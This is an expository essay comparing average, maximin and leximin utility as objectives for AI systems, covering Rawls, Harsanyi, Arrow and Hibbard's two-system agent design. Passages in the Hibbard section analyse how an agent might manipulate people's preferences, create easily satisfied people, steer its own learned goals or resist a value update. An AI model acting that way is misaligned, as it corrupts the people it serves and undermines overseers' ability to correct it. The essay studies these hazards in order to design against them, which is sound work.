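# Maximin and average utility in AI objectives, and where a pure minimum fails

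## How the average rule and the minimum rule combine people's utilities

An aggregation rule turns many people's utilities into one number. A person's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that person or how highly he or she rates it. Welfare economists have argued over such rules for most of a century. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question, because a system built to maximise a single quantity on behalf of many people must first combine their utilities.

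The average rule scores an outcome by the mean of everyone's utilities. The minimum rule, or maximin, scores it by the lowest individual utility and picks the outcome where that figure is highest. The two rules can rank outcomes in opposite orders when a large gain for some people comes with a loss for the person at the bottom. Maximin also has a weakness as an objective for a machine. A machine following it puts all its effort into helping the least satisfied person, and has no guidance once nothing can raise that person's utility.

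### Why an AI needs a rule at all

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system's goals come from its operator alone, from social alignment, where its goals take in the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommendation model to keep users engaged. The model does what the developer wants but harms other people by sharply increasing political polarisation, and the developer carries on. To weigh such harms against the benefits, a designer needs a function that gives every option one score, and Korinek and Balwit offer the sum of utilities and the maximin function as the standard candidates. They caution that any such function presupposes that society can rank every option against every other, which it often can't.

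A designer who doesn't choose a rule for combining people's preferences still ends up using one. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to those choices, then train the language model to give answers that score well. When people disagree, the reward model must still give each answer a single score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this step already aggregates preferences, though it looks like plain statistics. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) says more bluntly that standard RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people's preferences.

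Some designers openly state which rule they chose. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's values as a vector of weights on the features of an outcome, scales the vectors to the same length and takes their arithmetic mean. Maximising the resulting score maximises the stakeholders' average utility, so this is the average rule. The paper notes that other rules could be used instead.

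### The rules as formulas

Write $u_i(x)$ for the utility of person $i$ under policy $x$, and let there be $n$ people. The average rule maximises

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x).$$

As long as $n$ stays fixed, this ranks policies exactly as the sum of utilities does, so results about the utilitarian sum carry over to the average. Maximin maximises

$$M(x) = \min_i u_i(x).$$

Leximin is maximin with a procedure for ties. It orders the utilities under each policy from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on until two differ. Utilities are compared by position, not by person, so the worst-off person under one policy need not be the worst-off under the other.

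A concave rule sits between the average and the minimum. It maximises

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(u_i(x)),$$

where $f$ rises ever more slowly, as the square root does. Lifting someone from 0.25 to 0.30 adds about 0.048 to that person's square root, while lifting someone from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.026, so the same gain counts for more near the bottom.

All of these rules arise in ordinary engineering problems. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power grid that cannot accept all the electricity its customers generate, so the operator must refuse some. The operator can minimise the total amount refused, which is the average rule. It can minimise the largest amount refused to any one customer, which is the minimum rule applied to losses. Or it can maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts it accepts from each customer. This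 last rule is concave, and it never refuses everything a customer generates, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount accepted nears zero.

### Three people and three policies

Suppose an AI has to choose among three policies, P, Q and R, for three people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
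| Q | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The average rule selects policy Q. Compared with R, Q lowers person 1's utility by 0.05 but raises person 2's by 0.35, so its average utility is higher.

Maximin rules out Q because its lowest utility is 0.25. It ties P with R, even though R is better than P for person 3 and worse for nobody, so an agent with $M$ as its objective has no reason to prefer R. Maximin satisfies the weak Pareto condition described in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont, 1985), which says that a change is an improvement if everyone gains. Read as a score, it fails the strong condition, which says that a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses.

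Leximin fixes this by comparing the next-lowest utilities whenever there is a tie. P and R tie on the lowest utility, 0.30, and on the second-lowest, 0.60. The third-lowest is 0.90 in R and 0.60 in P, so leximin picks R.

A concave rule can rank either Q or R higher. With the square root, Q scores about 0.81 and R about 0.76. With $f(u) = -1/u$, which bends much more sharply, R scores very slightly higher than Q.

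### What each rule has to know about people

Comparing the table's numbers between people may have no basis. Saying that person 1, at 0.30, is worse off than person 2, at 0.60, is a level comparison. Saying that person 2's gain of 0.35 is seven times person 1's loss of 0.05 is a unit comparison. Maximin and leximin need level comparisons, and the average needs unit comparisons.

We can check this on the example by changing the spacing of the numbers but not their order: 0.25 becomes 0.05, 0.30 becomes 0.50, 0.90 becomes 0.65, 0.95 becomes 0.70, and 0.60 stays the same. Because the order is unchanged, maximin still ties P with R and rejects Q, and leximin still picks R. But the average rule depends on the sizes of the gaps. The averages are now about 0.57 for P, 0.47 for Q and 0.58 for R, so the average rule switches from Q to R and ranks Q last.

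Adding 0.50 to person 1's utility under every policy in the original table, as if that person's scale had started from the wrong zero, doesn't change the size of any gain or loss. Every average rises by the same amount, so Q still has the highest. But the minimums become 0.60, 0.75 and 0.60, so maximin now picks Q too. Its choice changes because it uses only the lowest utility under each policy, and person 1 no longer has the lowest under P and R.

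A rule can do very little without some comparison between people. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule that uses only each person's own ranking of the options cannot meet a short list of mild conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another, on that person's own scale, does not help, as Amartya Sen recalls in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture. Sen first published this result in 1970, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers put it in more general form in 1977. Comparing people's levels of well-being does help, and even a bare ordering of who is better off than whom, with no measure of how much, is enough to escape Arrow's result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, likewise call richer information about people the most promising way out.

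Later theorems, which d'Aspremont presents together, tie each kind of comparison to a rule. They assume the strong Pareto condition and that people's names make no difference. If unit comparisons are allowed but level comparisons are not, the only possible rule is the sum, and hence the average. If level comparisons are allowed but unit comparisons are not, and people whom a choice does not affect must have no influence on it, the only possible rules are leximin and its mirror image, which favours the best-off person first. A very weak equity condition then rules out the mirror image.

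Peter Hammond derived leximin differently, from a condition about pairs of people. Under this condition, a change does not make things worse overall if it helps the worse-off of two people, hurts the better-off one but leaves them ahead, and affects no one else. The move from Q to R is such a change. Person 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.30, person 2 falls from 0.95 to 0.60 but is still ahead, and person 3 stays at 0.90. Anyone who accepts the condition must rank R at least as high as Q, and would have to even if person 1 gained only 0.001 instead of 0.05. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with strong Pareto and indifference to names.

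The average also satisfies the other conditions used to derive leximin from level comparisons, including the weak equity condition, so the choice between the two rules depends entirely on which comparisons of utility one allows. D'Aspremont calls this disturbing. A designer who decides that the data support only level comparisons has more or less chosen leximin, perhaps without thinking about fairness.

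What if both kinds of comparison are available? Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that the field then opens up to mixtures, for instance

$$(1-\alpha)\,A(x) + \alpha\, M(x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The mixture equals the average at $\alpha = 0$ and the minimum at $\alpha = 1$. In the example, Q scores $0.70 - 0.45\alpha$ and R scores $0.60 - 0.30\alpha$, so Q ranks higher as long as the minimum has less than two-thirds of the weight. The mixture also ranks R above P for any $\alpha$ below 1, which pure maximin does not.

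Leximin's ranking can also reverse over a difference far smaller than any plausible measurement error, which is a drawback for a machine that estimates utilities from data. If person 1 got 0.30 in Q instead of 0.25, leximin would rank Q above R, because the second-lowest utility is 0.90 in Q and 0.60 in R. If person 1 got 0.2999, leximin would rank R above Q. Eric Maskin showed in 1978 that requiring continuity, which excludes such jumps, rules out leximin and leaves the average.

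Both sorts of comparison require a choice of scale. The transplant study had to fix a common scale before taking a mean, and it could have used a different one. Hall and colleagues show that a simple way of setting the scale, dividing each person's figures by the range between that person's best and worst options, can make the ranking of two options depend on a third. They give two agents costs of (2, 4) under the first option, (4, 2) under the second and (3, 3) under the third. Each agent's costs span a range of 2, so the first two options tie. If the third option changes to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. The first option then beats the second, with a total scaled cost of 4/3 against 5/3, although the original costs of both are the same as before.

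Utility levels are also hard to compare. Sen describes people in lasting poverty or subjection who learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what they can get. If utility means reported satisfaction, such a person may not count as the worst-off, and maximin will then give priority to someone else.

Still, rough comparisons are often enough. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can judge that Nero's enjoyment was smaller than the other Romans' combined losses without an exact scale. Similarly, the average rule ranks Q above R unless a unit on person 1's scale is worth more than seven units on person 2's, so a designer who is sure the ratio is below seven can apply the rule without knowing the exact ratio.

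Ordinary RLHF data carry less information than either rule needs. A label records which of two answers one person preferred, but not how well off that person is or how much the difference matters. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative. If the three people compare P, Q and R in pairs and split evenly where they are indifferent, Q and R each score about 0.58 against the other two policies, and P scores 0.33. The average rule clearly selects Q and leximin clearly selects R, but the reward model would rate the two equally, because the data include neither the size of person 2's gain nor the fact that person 1 is the worst off.

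### What draws people to each rule

The average rule is appealing because it counts a gain of 0.1 as 0.1 whoever receives it. However, it ignores how the total is distributed. Sen points out that someone who gets little enjoyment out of income, for example because of a disability, would receive a smaller share of it under a rule that maximises the sum.

Maximin appeals for the opposite reason, because it never accepts one person's misery in exchange for the comfort of many. Policy Q makes person 1 slightly worse off to benefit person 2, and if the 0.25 stood for something dreadful, many people would prefer the minimum rule. But they may hesitate over the usual objection, which d'Aspremont records, that the rule rejects an enormous improvement for a great number of people if the worst-off person would lose something almost imperceptible. Maximin would still reject Q if a million people were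 in person 2's place. The philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice around the position of the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi defended the average against him.

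## Rawls's principle and the patients of Harsanyi and Arrow

John Rawls came to focus on the worst-off by asking what people would agree to, and he never proposed the minimum as a formula for combining utilities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he sought an alternative to utilitarianism as a basis for the institutions of a constitutional democracy. His critics, above all Harsanyi, responded with cases about patients and doctors, and they mostly treated his principle as maximin over utilities. How much these cases count against his principle depends on whether that reading is fair.

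### From the veil of ignorance to the difference principle

Rawls imagines people meeting to choose the principles of their society without knowing who they will be in it. He calls the meeting the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. The parties know general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, talents or tastes, and they can't tell how likely they are to end up in any particular place.

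Nobody in that position can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so the parties begin with equal liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. But some inequalities would leave everyone better off, for instance if higher pay draws people into training that benefits the rest. Rawls assumes that the parties feel no envy, so they would allow such inequalities as long as the people who gain least, who in effect have a veto, still gain something.

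The result is the difference principle, which holds that better prospects for the well-off are just only if they belong to a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled labourers only if cutting the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the labourers worse off. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over this principle, so society may not trade away anyone's liberty to raise the incomes of the least advantaged.

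Rawls supports the argument with an analogy to a rule for decisions under uncertainty, also called maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. In his illustration, one decision pays −\$700, \$800 or \$1,200 depending on circumstances, another −\$800, \$700 or \$1,400, and the last \$500, \$600 or \$800. The rule selects the last, because its worst outcome is still a gain. The last decision also has the highest average if the three circumstances are equally likely. Maximin and the average favor different decisions here only when the bad circumstance is fairly improbable, below about one chance in five if the other two are equally likely.

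Rawls thinks this rule is reasonable only for someone who has no sound estimate of the probabilities, who cares little for anything above the amount the rule guarantees, and whose other options include outcomes they could hardly accept. He argues that the original position comes close to meeting these conditions. The veil removes all knowledge of likelihoods, his principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and a utilitarian society might under some conditions permit serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

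### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to argue for maximizing average utility. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) notes that the economist William Vickrey had stated the idea in 1945, in a paper whose relevance everyone, including Arrow, had missed.

The derivation is short. Suppose a person will become one of the $n$ members of a society and treats every place in it as equally likely, tastes and abilities included. The chance of being person $i$ is $1/n$, so the person's expected utility under policy $x$ is

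$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, u_i(x) = A(x),$$

which is the average. Someone who wants the best prospects behind the veil will therefore pick the society with the highest average utility.

Rawls works through this reasoning himself and grants that it leads naturally to average utility if the parties are not averse to risk and assign equal probabilities when they have no information. But he denies that they should assign any probabilities. Arrow calls this an old and unsettled controversy. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage held that a rational person can put a probability on every uncertainty, while Frank Knight and others disagreed.

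On attitudes to risk, Arrow thinks Rawls made a mistake. The utilities in Harsanyi's formula come from a person's choices among gambles, so they already include however much that person dislikes risk. Arrow then shows that maximin is an extreme case of the average. Start with any positive scale $u$ that represents people's preferences when nothing is uncertain. For any $a > 0$, the function $-u^{-a}$ ranks outcomes in the same order, and a larger $a$ describes a person more averse to risk. Averaging $-u^{-a}$ over everyone gives the same ranking of policies as

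$$W_a(x) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x)^{-a}\right)^{-1/a},$$

and as $a$ grows without limit, $W_a(x)$ approaches the lowest utility. With $a = 1$ this is the sharply bending concave rule that put R just ahead of Q in the three-policy example. On this account Rawls and Harsanyi differ over how cautious a person behind the veil would be, and Rawls's answer is infinitely cautious.

Rawls accepted part of this. In the revised edition of his book, he says that the more the parties dislike risk, the more closely an average of this kind resembles the difference principle. But he did not accept that his case depended on caution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote for economists who had begun to apply maximin to income tax. He told them that maximin as a criterion of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and he set out to give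 reasons for the criterion that do not depend on the rule. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) calls an appeal to a psychological aversion to uncertainty "a very weak argument" and relies on publicity and reciprocity instead.

*A Theory of Justice* already includes an argument from reciprocity. People with greater talents have done nothing to deserve them. If society maximises a weighted mean of everyone's prospects, it treats further gains to these people as good in themselves, which Rawls says favours them twice. This argument for giving priority to the worst-off doesn't depend on a gamble. It is also much less like a proof, and in a preface dated 1990 Rawls conceded that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberties.

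### The flight, the antibiotic and the mathematics lessons

In 1975 Harsanyi published a critique of Rawls with examples meant to show that maximin gives absurd advice. In one, a person living in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a far better one in Chicago, which requires a flight that might crash. Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so it favors the New York job. Suppose the New York job has a utility of 0.40, the Chicago job 0.80 and death 0, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. The expected utility of going to Chicago is then 0.7999992, but maximin still favors New York. However, a walk to work in New York can also end in death. If we include that possibility, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally.

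This is a good objection to using maximin for everyday risks, but Rawls didn't use it that way. The traveller knows roughly how safe flying is and cares a lot about getting the better job, so the situation lacks two of the features that Rawls thought made maximin reasonable.

The pneumonia case is harder for Rawls because it involves two people and no gamble. A doctor has one dose of antibiotic and two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the dose to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate, while a utilitarian would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who could go on to live a normal life.

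To see what each rule does, let utility measure how well a person's whole life goes, so that someone who dies of pneumonia keeps the credit for the years already lived. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Who gets the dose | Otherwise healthy patient | Cancer patient | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy patient | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Cancer patient | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.25 |

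The average rule selects the otherwise healthy patient for treatment because he would gain 0.50 from the drug, while the cancer patient would gain 0.05. Maximin selects the cancer patient, and so does leximin, since there is no tie to break. Both would still select him if the drug gave him only one more day, worth 0.0001.

Concave rules can give the dose to either patient. If the table's numbers are the starting scale for Arrow's formula, the otherwise healthy patient gets the dose when $a = 1$ and the cancer patient gets it when $a = 2$. The choice switches at about $a = 1.35$. At $a = 10$, the two options score 0.200 and 0.250, which match their minimums to three decimal places. So a person who might turn out to be either patient can agree with maximin here without being infinitely cautious.

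Harsanyi's verdict also depends on what the utilities measure. Suppose they cover only the life still ahead. Treating the otherwise healthy patient then gives, say, 0.90 to him and 0 to the cancer patient, and treating the cancer patient gives them 0 and 0.05 respectively. The lowest utility is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the two choices equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the otherwise healthy patient, as most doctors probably would. To get Harsanyi's result, we have to assume that the cancer patient is worse off even than someone left to die of pneumonia, which is defensible if we judge whole lives.

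Nobody dies in his remaining case, so it avoids this difficulty. Two people have all their material needs met, and society has a surplus to spend. It can teach higher mathematics to one of them, who has an exceptional gift and longs to learn, or pay for training for the other, who has a severe mental disability and would benefit very little. Suppose the lessons raise the mathematician from 0.60 to 0.90 and the training raises the other person from 0.20 to 0.21. The lessons give the higher average, 0.55 compared with 0.405, but the training gives the higher minimum, 0.21 compared with 0.20, so maximin favors the training.

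Rawls's own discussion of education is slightly different. Under the difference principle, society should spend on schooling in whatever way most improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured, even if that means teaching the better endowed. A mathematician whose work eventually helped others could qualify. But Harsanyi's mathematician wants the lessons for their own sake and helps nobody, so under Rawls's principle the surplus goes to the other person, as Harsanyi says.

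Harsanyi's general objection is that the principle gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, so that even a trivial interest of that person overrides the gravest interests of everyone else. This correctly describes maximin over utilities.

### Arrow's costly treatments

Arrow's medical example is two years older than Harsanyi's and involves a whole society. In his review of Rawls's book, Arrow observes that there can easily be medical procedures that keep people "barely alive but with little satisfaction" and cost so much that they reduce the rest of the population to poverty. He writes that a maximin principle would apparently require society to adopt them.

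In a group of a hundred people, one patient has a utility of 0.02 without the procedure and the others have 0.70 each. The procedure raises the patient to 0.05 and impoverishes the others, who fall to 0.10. The average drops from about 0.69 to about 0.10, but the minimum rises from 0.02 to 0.05, so the procedure is better under maximin. That would change only if the cost pushed someone else down to 0.02 or below.

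Rawls had raised much the same objection to his own principle, using money instead of medicine. He admits it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the well-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compares this to a choice between one option that yields 0 or $n$ and another that yields $1/n$ or 1. Maximin always requires the second. When $n$ is 1,000, that means giving up a chance at 1,000 to guarantee at least 0.001, and Rawls agrees that beyond some point this is irrational.

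Rawls answers that such choices do not come up, because society is choosing institutions that must also protect equal liberties and open opportunities, not handing out arbitrary amounts of money to individuals. Under such institutions, the better-off gain mainly by doing things that help everyone else. Competition and wider access to education then reduce very large inequalities.

Arrow finds this hard to believe. A government that cuts both welfare payments and income tax for the rich benefits the well-off at the expense of the poor, and other examples are easy to find. He adds that the reply proves too much, because if everyone's satisfactions rise together, maximin and the sum of utilities recommend the same policies and no longer conflict.

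I think Arrow is right about the tax cut, but his second point is a little hasty because Rawls's assumption about shared gains is narrower than Arrow presents it.

Under what Rawls calls chain connection, any change that raises the prospects of the lowest group also raises those of the groups in between. This doesn't settle what happens when the lowest group loses. Past a certain point, giving more to the entrepreneurs may raise the average while the labourers' prospects fall. The average rule would still favour this change, which the difference principle forbids. So the two principles disagree precisely where gains no longer reach the lowest group, and chain connection can't rule out cases like Arrow's patients there.

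Rawls also says that his principle doesn't depend on chain connection. If chain connection fails, society must still do the best it can for the least advantaged, and the better-off have no veto.

### The limits Rawls set on his own principle

Rawls's other defences concern the principle's scope. It applies to the basic structure of society, meaning its major institutions and the way they distribute rights, opportunities and income over whole lives. Arrow fairly reports that the principles are for choosing institutions and don't cover separate decisions about who gets what. A doctor with one dose is making such a decision, so the limit answers Harsanyi's pneumonia case as he tells it. It is a weaker reply to Arrow, because a health system that impoverishes a country is a major institution by any standard.

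Rawls compares people by their primary goods, the things he assumes everyone needs whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. He does not ask how much happiness people get from these goods, because he expects people to fit their aims to their circumstances and wants a measure that everyone can check in public. On that measure, Harsanyi's two patients may be equally well off if they have the same income and rights, and the principle then gives no reason to favour the one with cancer.

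This choice matters most for people who are hard to please. Arrow describes someone who, for psychological or physical reasons, can't get much pleasure from anything. If society compares satisfactions, this person may well be the worst-off and so determine the whole distribution, while getting little out of the extra income. Rawls avoids this problem by comparing primary goods instead. He counts two people with equal incomes as equally well off, even if one is content with water and soy flour and the other is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs.

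But Arrow then considers a haemophiliac who needs about \$4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. An equal income hardly makes that person as well off as they are. Adding health to the list of primary goods would help, but then someone has to decide how much health is worth how much wealth, which brings back the comparisons between people that the list was meant to avoid.

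In the revised edition, Rawls assumes that everyone has physical needs and mental capacities within the normal range, "so that the questions of health care and mental capacity do not arise". This excludes the haemophiliac, the cancer patient, the person with the disability and Arrow's barely living patients. Rawls wants to settle first what is fair among people who take a full part in society throughout their lives, and he fears that harder cases would distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. This is a reasonable way to start a theory, but it leaves open the critics' question of what a just society owes to the people he sets aside.

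Rawls's principle also differs from a formula that runs over individuals because his least advantaged are a group. He suggests defining the group as everyone with roughly an unskilled worker's income or less, or as everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. One person with extraordinary needs can't dictate policy under either definition.

Later writers have often discussed the principle without these limits. Gibson, in *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, quotes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who interprets it as an instruction to maximise the happiness of the worst-off person, with leximin to break ties. Leximin ranks utilities of 6, 6 and 2 above utilities of 55, 5 and 2, even though one person loses 49 units so that another, who was not the worst-off, can gain one. Harsanyi's objection therefore still applies with the tie-breaking rule, but to gains for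 the second worst-off person.

### Which replies an AI designer can use

With Rawls in mind, Bill Hibbard considered in 2014 writing the minimum of people's felt satisfaction into an AI system's objective. A designer who does this can't use most of Rawls's replies.

The first limit to be lost is Rawls's restriction of the principle to basic institutions, because an agent that maximises an objective applies it to every action, including the choice of which patient gets the dose. A designer could use maximin only to set the system's general rules, such as how much of its effort each user can claim, and use a different objective to decide individual cases. That would be closer to Rawls, but the agent would no longer be maximising the minimum.

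The appeal to primary goods fails by definition, because the designer has chosen to measure satisfaction. It is also the easiest reply to restore, because the designer could instead measure what the system provides, such as access, accuracy or waiting time. A user who is never pleased but gets the same service as everyone else would then not count as worst-off. However, this change would also bring back the problem of the haemophiliac, since equal service does less for people with greater needs.

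Assuming that everyone's needs fall within a normal range is even less attractive. Rawls could postpone the hard cases to a later stage of his theory, but a system in use has to deal with everyone it encounters. If it ignored people with unusual needs, it would ignore many of the people someone might choose maximin to protect.

The remaining claim, that gains to one group usually reach the others, is still open because it is empirical and could be true of a particular system. A fault that the designer fixes for the worst-served users may have affected everybody. However, Rawls's reasons for expecting gains to spread come from how an economy works, with labourers and entrepreneurs depending on each other. An agent that can direct its effort at one individual has no such mechanism, and time spent on that person may do nothing for anyone else.

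Rawls saw the weakness of relying on facts in this way. He notes that when critics say utilitarianism could justify slavery, utilitarians reply that the sums never come out like that in the real world. He thought it safer to build the protection of liberty into the principles themselves. The same advice applies to a designer who hopes that an agent will never meet a patient like Arrow's. If the objective is only to maximize the lowest satisfaction level, nothing in it stops the agent from impoverishing ninety-nine people to raise the hundredth person's satisfaction from 0.02 to 0.05.

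## Hibbard's agent and its exclusive attention to the least satisfied person

In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) designs an AI agent that would act on behalf of everyone alive. Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, starts with the average rule, then tries the minimum instead and soon rejects it. The design is a mathematical definition that no computer could run exactly, but it is useful for comparing the two rules because only one equation changes between them.

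### A system that learns and a system that acts

Hibbard doubts that people can write down their own values. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly gave a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they preferred it. Hibbard compares specifying values with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real text did better than rules written by linguists. He expects statistical learning to work better for values too.

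This leads to a circular problem, because learning human values takes a powerful AI, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows them. Hibbard (2011) had argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model, so that it gains nothing by deceiving its own senses. In the book, he addresses the circular problem by giving these two steps to two systems.

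The first system only learns. It receives a record $h_m$ of people dealing with each other, with their surroundings and with AI assistants, and it looks for the model of the world that best explains the record:

$$q_m = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h_m \mid q)\,\varphi(q).$$

Here $P(h_m \mid q)$ is the probability of the record if model $q$ is true, and $\varphi(q)$ is the weight $q$ has before any evidence.

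The record has to include actions by AI systems so that the model can cover how people respond to them. But the learner would be dangerous if it could act. Hibbard therefore gives each person a separate assistant, which talks to that person and never to the other assistants. He considers these assistants much less dangerous because none of them can form a picture of society as a whole. The learner also can't improve its score by reporting a false model, because the score depends only on the model and a record that is already complete.

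The second system chooses how to act. For each course of action, it works out the futures that might follow and asks its model of each person, in ordinary language, to rate them from 0 to 1. It asks models because there are far too many futures for living people to rate. It averages each modelled person's possible answers, weighted by probability. For young children, the modelled parents or guardians answer. The system then combines the ratings into one number per future and picks the action with the best expected total over time, with a discount on later moments.

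In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) objected to an earlier version of this split, arguing that no agent can finish learning before it starts to act because new people with unknown values keep being born. Hibbard answers part of this objection in the book. The second system keeps relearning both the model and people's values, and he suggests that the people it already represents could decide by consensus who joins them.

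### Why people rate the future as they are now

In Hibbard's first version of the equations, each modelled person rates a future from inside it. Because people are part of the world the agent can change, it may get higher ratings by altering them than by helping them. Hibbard's first proposal, from 2001, had this weakness because it would have rewarded an AI for happy faces, voices and body language. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recalls that this line of work raised the question of how a machine built to maximise human happiness would measure its success, and reports Hibbard's response that a system which reduced happiness to a count of smileys would hardly be intelligent. In his book, however, Hibbard accepts that his early proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness.

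As a safeguard, Hibbard's agent takes its ratings from people as they are now. The agent runs two copies of its model, one at the present and one at the end of the possible future. The present-day version of a person explores the future through simulated images and sound, choosing where to look, and then rates it.

Suppose the agent can either find someone a better home or operate on that person's brain so that they will be delighted with anything. Afterward, the person would rate the home 0.6 and the operation 1, so an agent that used those ratings would operate. Today, the same person might also rate the home 0.6, but would rate the operation perhaps 0.05. Nothing the agent does later can change the person's standards today, so an agent that uses today's ratings gains nothing by making people easier to please.

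For a similar reason, Hibbard counts only the people who exist when the agent makes its calculation. Otherwise the agent might create new people who are easily satisfied. It would have this incentive under the average but not under the minimum, because a new person with a rating of 1 raises any average below 1, while adding people can never raise a minimum.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general idea of judging outcomes by people's initial preferences. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but after his conversion he scores each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive by the third exposure. If it used his original preferences throughout, it would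 not show him the theories.

But the same rule would keep Bob a believer if he was already one when the system learned his preferences. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

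Hibbard proposes relearning people's values regularly, since he thinks it would be catastrophic for AI systems to keep serving our old ones. This may not be enough because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone whom a system has locked into a preference may express it again. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an AI that learns its goals while operating may try to influence the data so that the goals become easier. Hibbard's agent avoids the most direct form of this problem because it judges every plan by its current values, not those it will learn later. But it may then have a reason to block the next update, a conflict that Hibbard recognises and tries to resolve with a different design in his next chapter.

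The safeguard also affects who counts as least satisfied. Under the minimum, the least satisfied person is the one whose present self rates the future lowest, who may not be the person who will feel worst in it. If Derek were miserable as a poet, the agent might not treat him as badly off until it next relearned his values.

### The average and the minimum in Hibbard's notation

Hibbard's equation 7.11 is the average rule:

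$$u_{q_m}(h', z', h_x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(h_x)(h_d(z')).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $q_m$ is the model of the world that the first system learned from the record $h_m$.
- $h'$ is a possible future record of the agent's actions and observations, and $z'$ is one way the modelled world could have developed to produce it.
- $D$ is the set of people whose ratings count, $d$ is one of them and $|D|$ is their number.
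- $h_d(z')$ is what person $d$ goes through in that future.
- $h_x$ is the record up to the moment from which the raters come. The agent sets it to $h_m$, which means the present.
- $u_d(h_x)(\cdot)$ is the rating, from 0 to 1, that person $d$ gives as he or she is at that moment.
- $u_{q_m}(h', z', h_x)$ is the resulting score for the future.

Equation 7.14 replaces the average with the minimum. If $r_d$ stands for person $d$'s rating of the future, $u_d(h_x)(h_d(z'))$, it reads

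$$u_{q_m}(h', z', h_x) = \min_{d \in D} r_d.$$

Hibbard considers the second equation because equation 7.11 is an average, and Rawls offered his principles as an alternative to average utility. The new equation would focus the agent on the people who give their futures the lowest ratings. Unlike Rawls, Hibbard measures well-being by these ratings. He argues that an objective measure would need rules and other people's judgments, both of which leave room for ambiguity and corruption.

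The agent can't be sure which future will follow an action, so it averages the score over the possible futures, weighted by probability. With equation 7.14, it therefore maximises the expected minimum, and the least satisfied person can differ from one future to the next.

For example, an action might lead to ratings of 0.2 and 0.8 for two people or, with equal probability, 0.8 and 0.2. Each person's expected rating is 0.5, but the expected minimum is 0.2. The agent would instead choose an action that leads to 0.3 for both people with certainty, although this lowers each person's expected rating.

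### What a gain is worth under each equation

If one person's rating rises by a small amount $\delta$ while everyone else's stays the same, the average over $n$ people rises by $\delta/n$, whoever that person is. The minimum rises by $\delta$ if that person alone has the lowest rating and stays below the next lowest. Raising anyone else's rating does not change the minimum.

Among 8 billion people, a gain of 0.1 for one person raises the average by only about 0.00000000001. If everyone except the least satisfied person gains 0.1, the average rises by almost 0.1, but the minimum doesn't change.

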